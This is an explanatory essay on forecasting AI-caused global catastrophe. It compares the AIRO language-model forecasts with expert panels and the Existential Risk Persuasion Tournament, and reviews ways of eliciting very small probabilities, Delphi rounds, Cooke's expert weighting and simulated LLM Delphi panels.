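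The four models' forecasts for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 differed considerably, with Opus 5 giving 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra giving 7.5%. The median, 6%, is the average of the other two forecasts. Neither of those is above 7.5%, so neither can be below 4.5%, and Opus 5 was therefore the only model to give a lower figure than the experts. If one of the other three models had also given 1.5%, the median would have fallen to somewhere between 3% and 4.5%. Two of the models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, so they are also likely to share some mistakes.

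### The yearly risk

Converting the forecasts to yearly risks makes their shape easier to see. If the chance of a catastrophe is P₁ by one date and P₂ by a later one, the average yearly risk in between is

yearly risk = −ln[(1 − P₂) / (1 − P₁)] / years

| Period | AI-caused: models | AI-caused: experts | Any cause: models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 months | 0.01% | 0.07% (average to 2030) | 0.04% |
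| From then to the end of 2030 | 0.14% | as above | 0.32% |
| 2031–2050 | 0.29% | 0.09% | 0.39% |
| 2051–2100 | 0.14% | 0.06% | 0.24% |

The experts' estimate of the yearly risk from AI stays roughly constant for the rest of the century. The models' estimate rises about fourteenfold after the first year, doubles again after 2030 and halves after 2050. The first rise could be anywhere from 9-fold to 28-fold, because a forecast of 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015% before rounding.

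A steep rise is reasonable if the models' estimates are based on AI becoming much more powerful within a few years. But the risk from other causes rises too. Subtracting the AI column from the last column gives a non-AI risk of 0.03% in the first year and about 0.18% a year after that, a sixfold increase. Timing may explain part of this, since a pandemic or famine that began next year might need longer than a year to kill 800 million people. AI could also make wars and pandemics more likely without counting as the direct cause. Another possible explanation is that the one-year estimates are based on nothing unusual happening, while the estimates for the longer period are just small percentages that sound plausible.

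AIRO's later forecasts can help decide between these explanations. Unless there is good news about AI safety before then, the 12-month forecast of AI-caused catastrophe made in September 2027 should be well above 0.01%. If it is still 0.01% in both 2027 and 2028, the one-year and multi-year forecasts are inconsistent. Testing the forecasts against outcomes would take far longer. By the rule of three from the section on scoring, it would take 7,500 years without a catastrophe to show that the yearly risk is no higher than 0.04%.

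A forecast of 0.01% also has to allow for the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that an expert's calculation of a tiny probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model's argument for 0.01% has a serious flaw, and that the risk would then be 1%. This adds 1% × 1% = 0.01%, which roughly doubles the estimate. The paper's test case is physicists' calculation of the risk that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would destroy the world.

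The institute justifies trusting AIRO on the grounds that an AI system has matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. It calls this only "some basis" for believing that AI forecasting may now be state of the art, and acknowledges that AIRO's forecasts differ from those on ForecastBench.

AIRO's conditional forecasts need even more caution. When each model assumed that AI capabilities in March 2027 would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. But Alexander reports that when the institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The specialists Alexander spoke to in November 2026 still thought models were worse than top superforecasters at such questions.

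### What would agreement prove?

If AIRO had matched the expert panel exactly, that would have been weak evidence that either was right. Language models have read many published estimates of catastrophic risk in training, and AIRO's models can look up the latest ones. Suppose a model's estimate and an expert's have errors of the same typical size on a logarithmic scale, with a correlation of ρ. Averaging the two multiplies the typical error by

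√[(1 + ρ)/2]

A second estimate removes 29% of the error if the two estimates' errors are independent, but only about 3% if their correlation is 0.9. AIRO's estimates differ from the panel's, so the models at least didn't just copy the panel's numbers.

A tester could measure how much a model copies expert estimates by giving it the same background material in separate conversations, with an invented expert survey attached. The survey's median would be 0.5% in one version and 8% in the other. Some difference between the model's forecasts is reasonable, since a survey of experts is evidence. But if the forecasts closely follow the survey's median, the model's agreement with a real survey is weak evidence that it can estimate the risk independently.

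How closely the models agree with experts also depends on which experts are asked. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. AIRO's estimate of 19% for a catastrophe by 2100 is almost the same as the specialists', but about twice those of the superforecasters and the 2026 expert panel.

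Morris (2023) writes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that on the questions with the largest initial disagreements, such as extinction from AI, participants disagreed nearly as much after debating as they had at the beginning. Who took part may also have influenced the results. In a comment on Morris's post, Vasco Grilo quotes the tournament's report as saying that about 42% of the specialists, but 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about these risks.

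### How accurate were the tournament's forecasters?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The first three rows of the table concern scores on benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

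| What AI achieved | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

One misjudgement about the speed of AI progress affects all four results, so together they are closer to one large miss than to four separate ones. If they were independent, the superforecasters' numbers would give a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. The shared miss still matters for AIRO, because most of the pre-2050 risk in the models' estimates comes from AI.

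Although the forecasters were too cautious about some technologies, they greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the specialists' was 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants did no better than a rule predicting that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. That rule gives every unprecedented catastrophe a probability of zero, so its success is little help in estimating the chances of extreme outcomes.

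The most important result for AIRO is that participants' accuracy on these short-range questions barely correlated with their estimates of long-range risk. If short-range accuracy doesn't show which people to trust about 2100, it may not show which language models to trust either. The evidence is limited because, with only 38 questions, luck could hide a real correlation. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

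In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a 2022 working paper on the design of such tournaments, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock address the objection that long-range accuracy quickly falls to chance. They expect the most useful forecasters to be people who revise their short-range forecasts well, and so help governments adjust in time, rather than people who can see decades ahead. By that standard, AIRO's weekly revisions might be more useful than its figure for 2100.

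Experts' estimates also imply how often a smaller disaster would grow into a global catastrophe. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. If events arrive independently, 62% implies an average of about 0.97 such events, and the 2% for a global catastrophe implies about 0.02. Roughly one in 48 of the smaller events would therefore have to grow into one that kills a tenth of humanity. With the tail exponent of 0.62 that Cirillo and Taleb estimated for epidemics, the chance of going from 50 deaths to 800 million would be about 1 in 29,000. The experts may still be consistent if they believe that a global AI catastrophe would be a different kind of event, such as a loss of control, rather than a very large accident. In that case, the extrapolation methods from the previous section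 couldn't be used to check their 2%.

### Asking people for very small probabilities

Experts are an unreliable standard for events with probabilities below 1%, because people's answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Morris explains that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but overestimate it once a question makes them think about it. When a survey asked members of the public for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5%. When another version asked for odds and gave examples, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. The two versions differed in both format and examples, so we can't tell which mattered more.

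Language models could have the same weakness. GPT-5 Mini, for example, often repeated a number that was in its prompt only to show the format. Testers should therefore ask for the probability of each extreme scenario both as a percentage and as "one in how many", with and without examples. If the answers differ by a factor of 100, the format matters more than any difference a comparison with experts could reveal.

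Researchers have tried several ways to get better probability estimates from experts. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) describes a probability wheel with a coloured section. The expert chooses between winning a prize if the wheel stops on that section and winning it if the event occurs. The researcher adjusts the section until the expert has no preference, and its share of the wheel gives the expert's probability. For a 0.1% risk, the section would be about a third of a degree wide, too thin to judge by eye. Bets on a global catastrophe are also problematic because the expert may not survive to collect the prize.

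*How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes similar problems in a Dutch project on cancer of the oesophagus. Doctors who marked several probabilities on one line tended to space the marks attractively. Asking them to picture 100 patients also failed, because the disease is so rare in the Netherlands that they couldn't imagine 100 patients with the same specific characteristics. Using lotteries to elicit the probabilities took too long, because the project needed thousands of them.

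People may find it easier to compare the likelihoods of events than to put numbers on them. *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks* (2019) proposes that an expert carefully estimate the probability of one reference event, then rate each other event as more or less likely. A formula converts the ratings into probabilities. Morris suggests comparing each risk with a familiar one, such as a lightning strike. In a reply, Stan Pinsent proposes asking for the order of magnitude first (between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, for example) and then narrowing it down. Morris also planned to test forecasters in simulated worlds where researchers know the true probabilities. The SimCity test later did this with language models.

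All of these methods would be easy to use on a language model, which can make hundreds of comparisons without fatigue. A tester could ask a model to compare 50 risks in pairs, including 20 with well-known frequencies. The resulting ranking would place a catastrophe between two known risks without requiring the model to state a tiny probability.

### Delphi rounds

Organizations that rely on expert estimates often use a formal procedure to collect them. The best known is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Each expert reads the same briefing and gives an estimate with written reasons, without seeing the others' answers. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower figures. The experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the answers settle. Anonymity keeps the most senior person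 from deciding the result, and the written reasons let experts share what they know.

Delphi studies can still define an outcome differently from other forecasts, which makes their estimates hard to compare. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 Delphi study of 272 experts, looks far more alarming than either AIRO or the institute's panel. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years (MIT, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*), while AIRO's figure for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 is 0.47%. But the study defines "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). AIRO's threshold for deaths is about 800 times higher, and it doesn't count financial losses of any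 size.

The answer scale may also have raised the experts' estimates. They gave probabilities for five levels of harm, from minor to catastrophic. An expert with no firm opinion might spread the probability evenly, which would put 20% on the worst level. A language model that has to assign probabilities to five scenarios could make the same mistake, so testers should check whether its probability for the worst outcome falls when they add mild scenarios to the list.

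### Scoring a model as one more expert

A standard Delphi panel gives every expert an equal say, even though some are much better calibrated than others. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that weights experts by their performance on "seed" questions, which come from the same field and have answers that the researchers know or soon will. Every expert answers both the seed questions and the study's main questions, giving 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each quantity.

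These three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Cooke measures the mismatch over N questions by

D = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

where s is the actual share of answers in an interval, p is the expected share, and Σ means adding up the four intervals. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by luck, which statisticians read off a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

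An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke also calculates an information score, which is higher when the ranges are narrow. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Experts with very poor calibration can get zero weight.

Nothing in the method requires the expert to be human. Here is an invented panel of two people and a language model with 20 seed questions:

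| | Below p5 | p5 to p50 | p50 to p95 | Above p95 | Calibration | Information | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.8 | 66% |
| Expert B | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.0009 | 2.0 | 0.2% |
| Model | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 34% |

Expert B's narrow ranges have the highest information score, but they miss 9 of the 20 answers, so B gets almost no weight. The model's ranges contain 15 of the 20 answers, or 75%, which is about what QuantSightBench found for GPT-5.4. If Expert A gives a catastrophe a 2% chance, B gives it 0.1% and the model gives it 6%, the weighted forecast is about 3.3%, compared with 2.7% if all three have equal weight.

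To avoid leakage, the seed questions should concern unpublished measurements, or quantities that researchers will learn only after the panel has answered.

Cooke's method is better suited to ranges than to extremes. Like other scores based on a few quantiles, it doesn't measure how far the true value lies above the highest quantile, so an expert whose one-in-a-thousand estimates are very poor can still receive the highest weight. The method also assumes that performance on seed questions carries over to the questions being studied, and the tournament's results give reason to doubt that for long-range risks.

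### Panels made of language models

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the whole expert panel with language models. A model plays several experts with different backgrounds, and another instance acts as facilitator. A three-round study with human experts usually takes three to four months, while a simulated one takes little enough effort to repeat whenever the evidence changes.

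Since the true values of most risks are unknown, Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks, which can be checked. They hid one agent's success rate on a benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the remaining results. The estimates of the two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.3 to 20 points for guessing the average of the remaining results. The two models' calibration errors were between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points.

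That is good performance, but it is weak evidence about rare events, because success rates on a benchmark are ordinary percentages and the panel had similar agents to compare. An error of 1.6 points would be more than three times AIRO's forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030. The largest deviation on one benchmark came when the hidden agent had done better than every agent the panel had seen, which is the closest this test comes to an extreme outcome. The panelists' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, though Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating the ranges as confidence intervals. These tests used a single round of answers, so they don't show whether the Delphi rounds helped.

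The simulated panels gave answers similar to those of human experts on most questions from three earlier studies. They differed most on long-range projections and on counts with no upper limit, which matter most for extreme scenarios. One of the studies, from 2019, concerned how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. Lorenz and Fritz argue that the models can't have memorized the answers, because the projections extend to 2300. But the experts' published projections could still have been in the models' training data.

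SaferAI, a non-profit that builds quantitative models of AI risk, ran another of the studies in 2025. It divided cyberattacks into steps and collected estimates for them from a human Delphi panel and from language models playing experts. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware scenario, their simulated panels differed systematically from the human panel. They traced the gap to an ambiguous question, and the estimates became consistent after they reworded it. Being able to read every panelist's reasoning helps here. But researchers who look for ambiguities only where the answers disagree will overestimate agreement, so they should examine the wording just as closely where the answers agree.

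In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop with 22 experts to list unsolved problems, including how to collect expert estimates and how to validate finished models. Traditional risk assessment, which engineers developed for nuclear power and aerospace, assumes that people can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that this is a poor fit for AI systems in open-ended environments. One framework they review therefore gives broad bands of risk with stated assumptions instead of exact probabilities.

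Their objection applies to human and simulated panels alike. Even if a panel gives every step in a risk model a well-calibrated probability, the total risk estimate will be too low if the catastrophe happens in a way the model leaves out. Filling in the probabilities takes much less work with simulated experts, so researchers could spend more time looking for missing scenarios.
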